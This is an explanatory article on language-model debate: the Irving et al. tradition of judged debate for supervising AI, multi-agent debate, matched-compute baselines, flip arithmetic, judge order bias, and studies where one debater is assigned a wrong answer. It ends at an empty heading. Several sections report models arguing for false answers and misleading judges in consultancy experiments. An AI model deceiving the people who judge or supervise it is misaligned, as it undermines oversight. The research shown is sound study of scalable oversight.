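# Role Assignment in Language-Model Debate and Its Effect on Verdict Accuracy

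## What is a role in a language-model debate, and what is a verdict?

A language model is a program, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, that generates text in reply to a written instruction called a prompt. In a language-model debate, several models, or several copies of one model, argue about the same question, and some procedure turns the argument into a single answer, called the verdict. Verdict accuracy is the share of questions on which the verdict is correct. It measures the debate procedure as a whole, since a debate can contain an excellent argument and still end in a wrong verdict.

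Designers often write a different prompt for each debater. A role is any instruction that makes one debater behave differently from another, such as "argue for answer A", "you are a cardiologist" or "look for errors in the last solution". An instruction that every debater shares is not a role in this sense. Whether roles raise verdict accuracy depends partly on what the debate is for, and researchers have built debates for two purposes.

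### Two traditions

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed judged debate, the older tradition, as a way for people to supervise AI systems on problems too hard for them to check directly. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides who won. The game is zero-sum, so training pushes each debater to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal rests on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". In the paper's example, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge has to settle only the last point in dispute, without considering every possible destination.

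"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six randomly chosen pixels named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one committed to their answers and then chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. The debaters were search algorithms, so the result is evidence about the game but only weak evidence about arguments in words.

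In the proposal by Irving and colleagues, both debaters choose what to argue for and may agree, so neither has to lie. Irving and colleagues assigned one player to be honest and the other to lie only in their experiments, to test whether honesty would win. Many later studies also fix the sides in advance. Their usual baseline is consultancy, in which a model argues for one answer before the judge, with no opponent.

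The other tradition is multi-agent debate, whose only aim is a better answer. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) had copies of one model answer a question separately. Each copy then read the others' answers and revised its own, for a few rounds. There was no judge, and in the main experiments every copy had the same prompt. With three copies and two rounds, accuracy on arithmetic problems was 81.8%, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a majority vote among three independent copies. That vote is a form of self-consistency, which means sampling one model several times independently and taking the most common answer. However, debate generated at least six answers per question, while the vote used only three, so the comparison was not matched for computation.

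*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two traditions for much the same reasons. In a judged debate, the judge usually knows less than the debaters or is less capable, and the debate succeeds if it helps that judge decide. A multi-agent debate succeeds if the group outperforms its members or a way of pooling their answers that uses less compute. A role could plausibly help with one of these goals without helping with the other.

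### Kinds of role, kinds of verdict

An assigned stance is an answer or side that a debater must defend, even if it would otherwise have chosen another. An expert persona is an instruction to answer as a specialist, such as a physician or a civil lawyer, but leaves the choice of answer open. A functional role is a job in the debate, such as proposing a solution, criticising it or verifying a calculation. It need not fix a side either. For example, the critic in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues reads a proposed solution and decides whether to agree.

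The literature does not use these words consistently. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, classifies stances as "personas", along with expertise and personality, and uses "roles" only for functions. It also counts some critics as stances, on the grounds that a devil's advocate has to oppose. Anyone comparing two studies of "role-based debate" therefore has to read the prompts.

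*MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025), a software framework for running debates with interchangeable parts, gives workable definitions of the three main ways to reach a verdict. Under voting, the debaters talk for a fixed number of rounds, three by default, and then each votes for a solution. If they tie, they hold another round and vote again. Under consensus, the debate continues until enough debaters agree, and the designer sets the threshold at more than 50%, more than 66% or 100%. With three debaters, the first two thresholds are equivalent because two out of three is 66.7%. Under judging, a person or model that has not argued for any answer reads the solutions and decides. In *MALLM*, the judge can also combine several solutions into a new one.

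A vote can end two to one and leave the disagreement on record, whereas a consensus rule continues the debate until disagreement has shrunk enough or the turns run out. Of the 151 debate designs that Motger and colleagues found in their 141 studies, 52.3% leave the verdict to the group and 39.1% to a judge. Among the 97 designs that specify a decision rule, 46.4% use a majority vote and 20.6% use consensus.

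### One question under three designs

A question from Japanese law illustrates these choices. In *L-MAD*, a study of debate on legal questions, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) give models an article of the Civil Code and a statement, and ask whether the article supports the statement. Article 9 concerns adult wards, people whose affairs a guardian manages. It makes a ward's legal acts voidable, except for the purchase of daily necessities and other acts of day-to-day life. The statement is that a guardian may cancel a ward's purchase of daily necessities if the ward bought them without the guardian's consent. The correct answer is no, but it is easy to overlook the exception. On another article with a similar exception, a single model made that mistake in all three runs.

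**No roles.** Three copies of a model receive the prompt that Nguyen and colleagues wrote for a single model. It describes the model as a legal expert versed in the Civil Code, supplies the article and the statement, and asks for Y or N with a short reason. No copy has a role, because all three are described as the same expert. Suppose two copies notice the exemption and answer N, while the third stops at the main clause and answers Y. Under the procedure of Du and colleagues, each copy then receives the other two answers and their reasons, with a request to treat them as "additional advice" and give "an updated response". If the third copy changes its answer to N, that is a corrective flip, a change from wrong to right during the debate. Nothing in the prompt favours that direction, so one of the other copies could just as easily change to Y, which would be a harmful flip. After the last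 round, a program counts the answers, and the verdict is No if at least two are N.

Debaters can be assigned opposite answers, and the appendix of *L-MAD* contains prompts for two advocates and a judge that can be used this way. The first advocate is a civil litigator whose "sole objective" is to prove that the article entails the statement. The second is a civil lawyer who must prove that it does not. The litigator has the wrong answer but can argue that a ward's acts are generally voidable and that the guardian never consented. The lawyer cites the exemption in Article 9. The litigator might reply that the exemption covers only trivial sums. The judge must check both arguments against the Code, and Article 9 mentions no such limit, so a careful judge answers No. A vote between the debaters would be useless because each answer is assigned one debater in advance. Their positions therefore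 carry no information about which answer is correct, and the judge must rely on their arguments.

**Expert personas.** The *MALLM* prompts of Becker and colleagues better suit experts with no fixed side. A model first reads the task and invents participants one at a time, each meant to complement the ones before. For Article 9, it might invent a scholar of the Civil Code, a practitioner who handles guardianships and a consumer lawyer. Each participant's prompt contains its name and description, the task, the current solution and the discussion so far. The participant must mark its reply as agreement or disagreement, and if it disagrees, it must explain why and offer a better solution. Suppose the scholar opens with Yes. The practitioner disagrees, points to the exemption and proposes No, and the consumer lawyer agrees with the practitioner. Under majority consensus, the debate ends there.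 Under voting, it would run for the full three rounds, and each participant would then pick from a numbered list of the final answers. The designer hopes that a "guardianship practitioner" is more likely to bring up the exemption than a copy of the model with no description.

These prompts also affect transfer, which is when a role design keeps its benefit on a new dataset or model with no change to the prompts. The litigator's instructions name the Japanese Civil Code, so using them for medical questions would require rewriting them. A generator that creates new experts for each task could be tried on medical questions unchanged, though it might not help there.

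Real designs mix the kinds of role, as *L-MAD* does. Nguyen and colleagues call all three characters expert personas, but the litigator also has a stance and the judge also has a function, so we cannot attribute any gain over a single model to expertise alone. It is also unclear how firmly the agents held their stances. In all four debate transcripts in the study, the three agents give the same answer in the first round, which is unexpected from advocates told to prove opposite things.

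### Why designers expected roles to help

The case for roles starts from a weakness that Du and colleagues noticed in their first experiments, where identical copies of a model were "agreeable". The copies nearly always converged, sometimes on a wrong answer that they all affirmed confidently. Prompts that made each copy more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. In a side experiment, the researchers told the copies to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, and accuracy on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. They tested one hundred questions, so the gain amounts to about three questions and could easily be noise.

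*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) named a related problem "Degeneration-of-Thought". Once a model is confident of an answer, asking it to reflect produces no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. The paper's remedy was to have debaters argue "tit for tat" while a judge manages the exchange, although only a modest level of opposition worked well. *ChatEval* (2023), a system in which debating models grade other models' texts, came closer to a direct test. Its designers gave two debaters the same role description and left the other prompts unchanged. The debate then did worse than with diverse roles and no longer improved effectively on a single model.

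More recent work puts numbers on the weakness, and it has two parts. Copies share mistakes before they exchange a word. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how far errors coincide between separate runs, and found a correlation of about 0.68 for runs of the same model against 0.40 for runs of different models. A standard formula converts such a correlation, written ρ, into the number of independent voters that a group of *n* is worth:

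$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten copies with a correlation of 0.68 are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters.

Debate then removes much of the independence that was left. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three copies of a model debating for twelve rounds with three copies that reconsidered their answers equally often without seeing one another's. It tested three open-weight models of roughly 8 to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. On questions where the copies had disagreed at the start, the debating trio ended up worth 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, and the isolated trio 1.70 to 2.10. In the main three-round runs, unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more frequent with debate than without it, so a unanimous trio is much weaker evidence than it looks. Accuracy still rose by about one point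 over the initial vote for two of the models, and the change for the third was inconclusive.

Assigning roles is a simple way to address both parts of the problem. Different instructions might lead copies of a model to different first answers, and telling a debater to defend a side should make it less likely to give in. But a role changes only the prompt, so three experts built on one model have the same gaps in their knowledge. Nguyen and colleagues found that every method failed on roughly 17–24% of their questions, mostly because the answer required legal knowledge that the supplied article did not contain. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that neither new random seeds nor a mixture of different models noticeably kept agents from becoming alike. If using different models does not keep a group diverse, different job titles seem unlikely to help much. Assigned stances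 may be more effective, since they explicitly require the disagreement that seeds and model mixtures leave to chance.

### How common roles are

The counts describe the field up to July 2025, when Motger and colleagues finished the searches for their 2026 survey. An approach that compares several designs can count under more than one heading.

| Feature of the design | Share of 151 approaches |
|---|---|
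| Debaters have distinct personas (including stances) | 53.6% |
| Debaters share one persona | 44.4% |
| No persona beyond the task prompt | 53.6% |
| Personas chosen by the designer | 28.5% |
| Personas generated automatically | 17.9% |
| A judge | 38.4% |
| A summarizer, who condenses the debate | 21.9% |
| A leader, who manages turns | 17.2% |
| A verifier, who checks facts or results | 6.0% |
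| An editor, who writes up the final answer | 3.3% |

The survey's persona figures must count at least 11 approaches both as having distinct personas and as specifying none, so they support no estimate more precise than "about half". The survey also gives no separate shares for assigned stances or expert personas, so it does not show how common either is.

*ChatEval* changed the debaters' personas and held the rest of the debate fixed, but designers who use distinct personas rarely test them in isolation this way. More often, they introduce the personas together with a new judge, turn order or decision rule, so a gain in accuracy could come from any of these changes.

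## How can one tell whether a role changed accuracy?

Suppose a designer gives three copies of a model different personas, lets them debate for three rounds and takes a vote, and the verdicts are six percentage points more accurate than the model's single answers. The personas may have caused the improvement, but the copies also produced nine answers instead of one, read each other's reasoning and had two chances to reconsider, any of which could raise accuracy without roles. A fair test therefore needs several baselines, each of which rules out one of these other explanations.

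### What to compare the debate with

The obvious baseline is one model answering once, which takes the least compute. Comparing a debate with this baseline shows whether the whole procedure improves accuracy, but not why, because the two differ in sampling, voting, discussion and roles all at once.

Comparing the debate with self-consistency, using the same number of answers, removes the first two. Three debaters over three rounds generate nine answers, so the control is a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. If the debate is no more accurate than that vote, the discussion and the roles together helped no more than extra sampling would have.

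One can isolate a role's effect only by comparing the debate with an otherwise identical debate without roles. Both versions need the same models, number of debaters, rounds, speaking order and decision rule. They also need the same general advice, because a role prompt often contains useful instructions that have nothing to do with the role. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanic and Fortuna (2026) told a single model to work carefully, try several approaches and verify its answer, and gave it a larger text allowance. One Qwen model's accuracy on a set of hard exam questions rose from 57.3% to 66.7%. If a "careful verifier" persona includes such advice but the debaters without roles don't receive it, the persona will look more effective than it is.

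The same experiment included another control, in which copies revised their own answers without seeing the others' answers. This separates the benefit of revising from the benefit of reading other copies' arguments. The Qwen model's accuracy was again 66.7% in this control, compared with 60.7% when its copies debated.

*RADAR* (2025), a system in which four models jointly carry out safety evaluations, is a good example of the comparison that isolates roles. The paper tested the full system with roles, the same four models debating under one generic prompt, and the four models voting independently. The version with roles did best and the independent vote did worst, which is evidence for roles on that task. The ranking of the other two versions is less informative, because the independent voters had no extra answers to make up for the rounds of debate they missed.

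Judged debate should also be compared with the judge answering unaided, because the judge may already know the answer. Elasky and colleagues measured this baseline in two ways. In one, the judge model solved the problem itself. In the other, it labelled the proposed answer correct or incorrect without seeing any argument, which is closer to what a judge does in their debates. Comparing debate only with consultancy is not enough, because a persuasive consultant who defends a wrong answer can pull the judge below its unaided accuracy, and debate might then beat consultancy merely by returning the judge to that level. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) summarises earlier experiments as showing that debate does not consistently beat a judge answering directly when the debaters have no information that the judge lacks.

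### Debate against nine independent answers

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, ran the matched-budget comparison on 23 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from eleven vendors, ranging from 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. In the main comparison, three copies of a model without personas debated for three rounds and voted. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Every model answered the same 100 problems per task.

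| Mean accuracy over 23 models (%) | One answer | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Commonsense questions (CSQA) | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Mean | 80.4 | 84.4 | 84.8 |

Against a single answer, debate gained 4.0 points. Voting gained 4.4 with no discussion. On the commonsense questions the vote was ahead by more than chance would explain, and on the other three tasks the two methods were indistinguishable. (Adding personas to the debates lowered accuracy.)

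Comparing debate and voting at an equal number of answers favors debate, because debate still uses more computation. The two methods generated almost the same amount of text, but debaters must also read each other's answers in every round. Counting everything the models read and wrote, debate used 3.4 times as many tokens (word fragments) as voting and took 1.6 times as long to run.

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, used a stricter accounting, in which reading and reasoning draw on one fixed allowance. If a debater has *W* tokens in total, the question takes *q* of them, and each of the other *n* − 1 debaters sends a message of *m* tokens, then the room left for reasoning, apart from a small fixed overhead, is

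$$g = W - q - (n-1)m$$

With an allowance of 2,500 tokens, a 200-token question and 300-token messages, a debater in a group of five has 1,100 tokens left to think after reading the question and the other four messages, while a model that answers independently has 2,300. Across five models and four benchmarks, self-consistency (voting over independent answers) matched or beat debate in 93% of 980 settings. In a paired statistical test, self-consistency was significantly better in 57% of the settings and debate in 0.5%.

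The 93% includes ties, and many of the settings deliberately used small token allowances. For one model on school word problems, the gap between voting and debate fell below one point at an allowance of 6,000 tokens and was indistinguishable from zero from there up to 32,000. The two studies therefore roughly agree that debate between identical copies ties with voting when the allowance is large and loses when it is small.

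Both studies used models that are small by current standards. Ferreira and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a frontier model already answers nearly every question on these benchmarks correctly, so debate has little left to improve. That is fair for school word problems, but strong models still fail on harder tests, and the tie may not extend to those tests.

### Empty answers that looked like a losing debate

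In Ferreira and colleagues' first comparison, debate scored 1.84 points below voting, but almost all of that gap came from a measurement error.

A model's context window is the amount of text it can handle at once. In a debate the transcript grows every round, and some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn. For five of the models, the transcript nearly filled a window of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, leaving no room to reply. These models returned empty answers, which the scoring program counted as wrong. When seven copies of one 27-billion-parameter model debated, between 93% and 100% of the final answers on three of the tasks were empty. Independent answers never hit the limit this way, because each starts from the question alone.

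Leaving out the affected runs shrank the deficit to 0.30 points. Repeating them with a window of about 131,000 tokens shrank it to 0.06, which is a tie. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the 27-billion-parameter model's debate accuracy was 24% with the small window and 82% with the large one.

A second mistake favoured debate. The software should have allowed reasoning models up to 40,960 tokens to think, but it did not match the names of eight of them and cut them off at 4,096. On GPQA this hurt the independent answers most, because the models often ran out of tokens halfway through a derivation, and debaters could then use an answer that a peer had already reached. Debate appeared to lead by 3.2 points, but after the correction it trailed by 0.6, which was again a tie.

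The way a program extracts answers can also introduce errors that an accuracy table does not show. Debaters quote one another before they conclude, so a program that takes the first answer it finds may credit a debater with an opponent's view. Ferreira and colleagues therefore scored the last answer stated. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that structured debate can shift a judge's decisions substantially. They argue that nobody can attribute such shifts to deliberation without logs showing how the software read each answer and handled any it could not read. Role prompts raise the risk of misread answers, because a debater playing a character may also depart from the requested format.

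### Answers gained and answers lost

A debate changes accuracy only through corrective and harmful flips. Let *A* be the accuracy before the debaters exchange anything, *c* the share of wrong answers that the debate corrects, and *h* the share of right answers that it spoils. The wrong answers make up 1 − *A* of the total, so corrections add *c*(1 − *A*). The right answers make up *A*, so spoiled answers remove *hA*:

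$$A_{\text{final}} = A + c(1-A) - hA$$

The debate helps only if the second term is larger than the third, which means

$$\frac{c}{h} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

The right-hand side is 2.3 when the debaters start at 70% accuracy and 9 when they start at 90%. A debate that is five times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one therefore helps the first group and harms the second, which has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to lose.

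The split comes from research on self-correction, where a single model reconsiders its own answer. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) measured how often models kept right answers and how often they repaired wrong ones, and Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, put the two rates into this equation. The equation only counts answers that change between right and wrong, so it also holds for debate. Two of Zhang's cases show how much the result depends on starting accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B began with 17.4% of a set of school word problems right. On revision it repaired 35.0% of its errors and spoiled 19.1% of its right answers, and accuracy rose by 25.5 points. The larger Llama-3.1-70B began at 89.3% on a set of yes-or-no reading questions. It also repaired 35.0% of its errors and spoiled only 5.4% of its right answers, yet accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Its repair rate was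 6.4 times its spoiling rate, but at that starting accuracy the ratio had to be 8.4 to avoid a loss.

All three quantities matter when testing a role, because a persona or an assigned stance can change the first answers too. For example, plain debaters might start with 70 of 100 questions right, correct 12 wrong answers and spoil 6 right ones, and finish at 76. Debaters with roles might start at 66, correct 16 and spoil 6, and also finish at 76. The roles led to a third more corrections but no gain in accuracy, because the four extra corrections only made up for four extra errors that the roles caused in the first answers. Reporting only the corrections would make the roles look like an improvement.

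Even if debate corrects more answers than it spoils, it may be no more accurate than voting. In the experiments of Ferreira and colleagues, 7.6% of individual debaters' answers flipped from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong, so the debaters did improve one another's answers overall. But a vote over independent answers also corrects for scattered errors, and in these experiments it did so at least as well as debate.

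*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) extends the calculation to several rounds by assuming that *c* and *h* stay constant. Accuracy then moves towards a limit of *c*/(*c* + *h*), which is about 82% for the plain debaters above. The assumption looks wrong for debate, though it may suit a model that revises alone. In ten mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues followed, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the first exchange and then stayed flat through the fifth round. Debaters who already agree probably have little reason to change their answers, so both rates drop after the first exchange.

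### Whether the difference could be luck

The plain debaters above went from 70 right answers out of 100 to 76. Only the 18 questions whose result changed, 12 for the better and 6 for the worse, help show whether chance could produce such a gain. The other 82 contain no evidence about which procedure is better. If the debate had no real effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be about 0.24. Researchers conventionally call a result significant only when this probability, the *p*-value, is below 0.05, so this gain is well short of significance.

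With the same rates on 200 questions, *p* would be about 0.065, still above the usual 0.05 threshold. On 400 questions, the split would be 48 to 24 and *p* would be about 0.006. Many debate studies use 100 questions per task, so real effects of several percentage points can go undetected and chance differences can look like effects.

This procedure is an exact version of McNemar's test, which Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) recommend in *When LLMs get significantly worse* for comparing two versions of a model. They use a one-sided test because they want to detect deterioration, but a role can help or harm, so a two-sided test suits it better. Both procedures must answer the same questions, and the result on each question must be recorded. Someone who has only the two totals must treat them as independent samples, and at 400 questions the *p*-value would then be about 0.055 instead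 of 0.006. To test a role, one counts the questions that the debate got right only with roles and those it got right only without them, then applies the same calculation.

A statistically nonsignificant result does not show that a role has no effect. Elasky and colleagues found no significant benefit from adding a critic for two pairs of models. They calculated that their samples could reliably detect only effects of about three to five points or more, and described the result as ruling out a larger gain, not every gain. Running many comparisons can lead to the opposite error of seeing an effect where there is none. Ferreira and colleagues compared debates among different models with matched votes twenty times, and debate did significantly better in one comparison. If there were no real differences, chance would produce an average of one significant result, in either direction, across twenty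 comparisons.

### Judges that approve everything

In some debates the judge labels a single proposed answer correct or incorrect, and accuracy alone can then mislead. In one pairing that Elasky and colleagues tested, the stronger model solved about 74% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved every solution would be right about 74% of the time but never catch an error. A protocol that made judges more inclined to approve solutions could therefore raise accuracy while making them useless as supervisors.

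Elasky and colleagues used macro-F1 instead. For each label, the F1 score combines two questions: how many of the answers that deserve the label received it, and how many of the answers that received it deserve it. With *TP* for labels correctly given, *FP* for labels wrongly given and *FN* for labels wrongly withheld,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. If 80 of 100 proposed answers are right, a judge that approves all 100 has an accuracy of 80%, an F1 of 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and a macro-F1 of 0.44. A judge that approves 68 of the right answers and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong ones also has an accuracy of 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.71.

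Even with a better metric, the measured benefit of a role depends on how well the judge does in the baseline condition. With a 35-billion-parameter judge, debate on the programming problems reached a macro-F1 of 0.833 and consultancy 0.692, a lead of 14 points. When Elasky and colleagues gave the same transcripts to a 122-billion-parameter judge, debate stayed at 0.837 but consultancy rose to 0.805, and the lead shrank to about 3 points. Simplifying the smaller judge's prompt halved the lead in much the same way. The 14-point lead is therefore specific to one judge and prompt, and a less suitable judge can make a role look more valuable.

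Adding a second consultant, which defended its own answer independently, produced no significant gain in that pairing and lowered the score in another, so the lead did not come from extra computation.

### Swapping and repeating

A judge may favor the first argument or the better writer. A judge that always picks the first speaker is 100% accurate if the debater with the right answer always goes first, and 0% accurate if that debater always goes second. Running every question in both orders gives 50%, the correct figure for a judge that ignores the arguments. When the debaters are different models, they also need to swap sides, so that each defends the right answer equally often. Every question then needs four debates, one for each combination of sides and order.

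Verdicts that change with the order are also less reliable. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on pairs of answers. A judge's first verdict agreed with the reference 60–69% of the time when its preference stayed the same after a swap, but only 47–51% of the time, about chance, when its preference changed. A fixed correction would not work, because the bias does not always favor the same position. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, found an advantage for the first speaker in group debates, while *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment* (2025) reports an advantage for the second debater before a judge.

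Repeated runs address another source of error, which is that the same model can answer the same question differently each time. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Even at a temperature of zero, which should remove the randomness, small rounding differences in the hardware can change an answer. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes ten runs of each system with identical settings on multi-step tasks. Success rates varied between runs, even at zero temperature, and according to the paper, a three-point gain on a single run could be pure chance. Debates probably amplify this variation, since a changed answer in the first round changes what the other models read.

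Repetition cannot replace a larger set of questions. Running the same 100 questions four times might give 48 corrections and 24 spoiled answers, the same totals as in the 400-question example, but the *p*-value of 0.006 would be wrong. The four results for each question are not independent, because a question that suits a role will tend to suit it every time. Averaging the runs for each question before comparing across questions avoids this error. Ferreira and colleagues repeated their test of mixed teams on a second sample of problems from the same benchmarks, which is a less demanding test than using a different dataset. Debate trailed voting by 1.04 points on the first sample and 0.93 on the second, but the set of tasks with a significant difference changed.

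## Do judges decide better when two debaters are assigned opposite answers?

Judges usually decide better after a debate between two debaters assigned opposite answers than after hearing a single consultant. It is less clear whether they do better than they would alone. The gains are large when the debaters know something that the judge cannot look up, but for model judges they mostly disappear when everyone has the same information.

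### From two answers to a verdict

In an assigned-answer debate, the experimenter has one debater defend the right answer to a question and the other defend a wrong one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used a typical version with three rounds. In each round, both debaters wrote arguments of up to 150 words at the same time, so each could respond only to what the other had written in earlier rounds. They could also reason in a scratchpad hidden from the judge. After the last round, the judge read the transcript and picked one of the two answers.

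One debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* was about American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true answer was that the United States banned them and so held back an existing market. The false answer was that it funded exploratory research and then concluded that such flights were not viable. In the opening round, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The other argued that "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Judges who haven't heard of Concorde can't settle this from their own knowledge and must decide which debater to believe.

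In the matching consultancy, a single consultant gets 300 words per round, so the judge reads as much text as in a debate. Khan and colleagues ran consultancy twice per question, once for each answer, and averaged the results. The consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50%. In a debate, the judge always hears a case for the right answer, which makes consultancy a fairly easy baseline to beat.

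### Why a lie should be harder to defend

The case for debate rests on the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their example, a debater states how many primes there are below 1,048,576 (2^20). The judge can add and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count all the primes. To support the total, the debater must also state how many primes lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, only one number remains, and the judge tests it. The debater therefore cannot win with a false total if the opponent can always tell which half is wrong.

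More generally, let *H* be a quick check that the judge can apply to a question *q* and the debaters' statements *x*₀, *x*₁ and so on. The debater who speaks first can force a win if

$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \ldots) = 1$$

The first debater can force a win if they have an opening statement and a reply to whatever the opponent says at each turn, so that the judge's final check comes out in their favour. Irving and colleagues prove that with perfect play, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. With a single advocate, who can only offer a proof to check, the same judge can settle only problems in NP, which most computer scientists believe is a much smaller class. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, because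 neither people nor language models play perfectly.

A verbal argument can lack all the features that make the prime example work. A dispute about history may end in two statements that the judge cannot check. Debaters may invent evidence, and Irving and colleagues note that arguing about a coin flip is useless if nobody reveals the coin. The honest debater may miss the false step, or the judge may reward the better writer. It is therefore an empirical question whether lying is harder in a given setting.

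Assigning opposite answers makes debate easy to test. One debater always argues for the correct answer, so the judge's accuracy is how often that debater wins. However, this figure may overstate how well debate works if models argue less persuasively for answers they would otherwise reject.

### Debates about stories the judge has not read

According to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the first experiments, in 2022, had people debate reading-comprehension questions for one or two turns and did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

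In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) allowed longer exchanges. They chose hard questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Debaters could quote short passages, and the software highlighted genuine quotations so that nobody could pass off invented text as a quotation. Most participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team. After each round, the judge could ask questions and then continue or end the debate.

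| Judge accuracy (%) | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human debaters, human judges | about 50 | 74 | 84 |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debaters, human judges | about 50 | 80 | 78 |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, model judges | 48 | 54 | 76 |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo debaters, human judges | 60 | 78 | 88 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debate than in consultancy, a significant difference (*p* = 0.04). When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, there was no detectable difference in accuracy between the two formats. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted the story less than half as densely as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. Judges rated it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for people.

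GPT-4 was also bad at deceiving judges, which made consultancy look better. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its lies were clumsy enough to spot.

Accuracy alone hides how much these sessions cost the judge. Michael and colleagues scored judges by

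$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge extended the session. A judge who says fifty-fifty and stops at once scores −1. The average was −0.89 after human debates, but between −1.16 and −1.24 in the other three conditions. Once time and misplaced confidence counted against the judges, only human debate was better than not listening at all.

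A few months later, Khan and colleagues found that debate between models clearly improved judges' accuracy on the same kind of question. They generated 16 candidate arguments for each turn and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. With these arguments, model judges were 22 percentage points more accurate under debate than under consultancy, and human judges were 10 points more accurate. Letting human judges ask questions during the debate made no difference to their accuracy.

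To test the central claim more directly, Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament of 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of this optimisation. Debaters were generally more persuasive when they had the right answer. As debaters became more persuasive overall, this advantage grew and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

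These debates all depended on a tool that checked quotations against the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a plot in which that answer was right, and the judge could not tell that it was invented.

### When the judge can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the gain persists when no text is hidden from the judge. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each. Three had an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, so any advantage had to come from the debaters' greater ability. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants, and four models of varying strength served as judges.

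Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but it beat the judge answering alone much less consistently. The table leaves out the one task with images, on which debate made no significant difference.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Text tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better than alone | Worse than alone |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (*p* = 0.037) |
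| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Every judge did best when it could read the article itself. When the article was hidden, debate recovered only some of the missing information. This shortfall is no objection to debate if the judge cannot read or understand the source, which is the situation debate is meant for. But a large gain in a hidden-text experiment is weak evidence of how well debate would work for a judge who has the evidence and finds it hard to reason about.

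These models are all several generations old, but the comparison is still useful because the debaters and procedure stayed the same while the tasks and judges varied.

### How much does rebuttal contribute?

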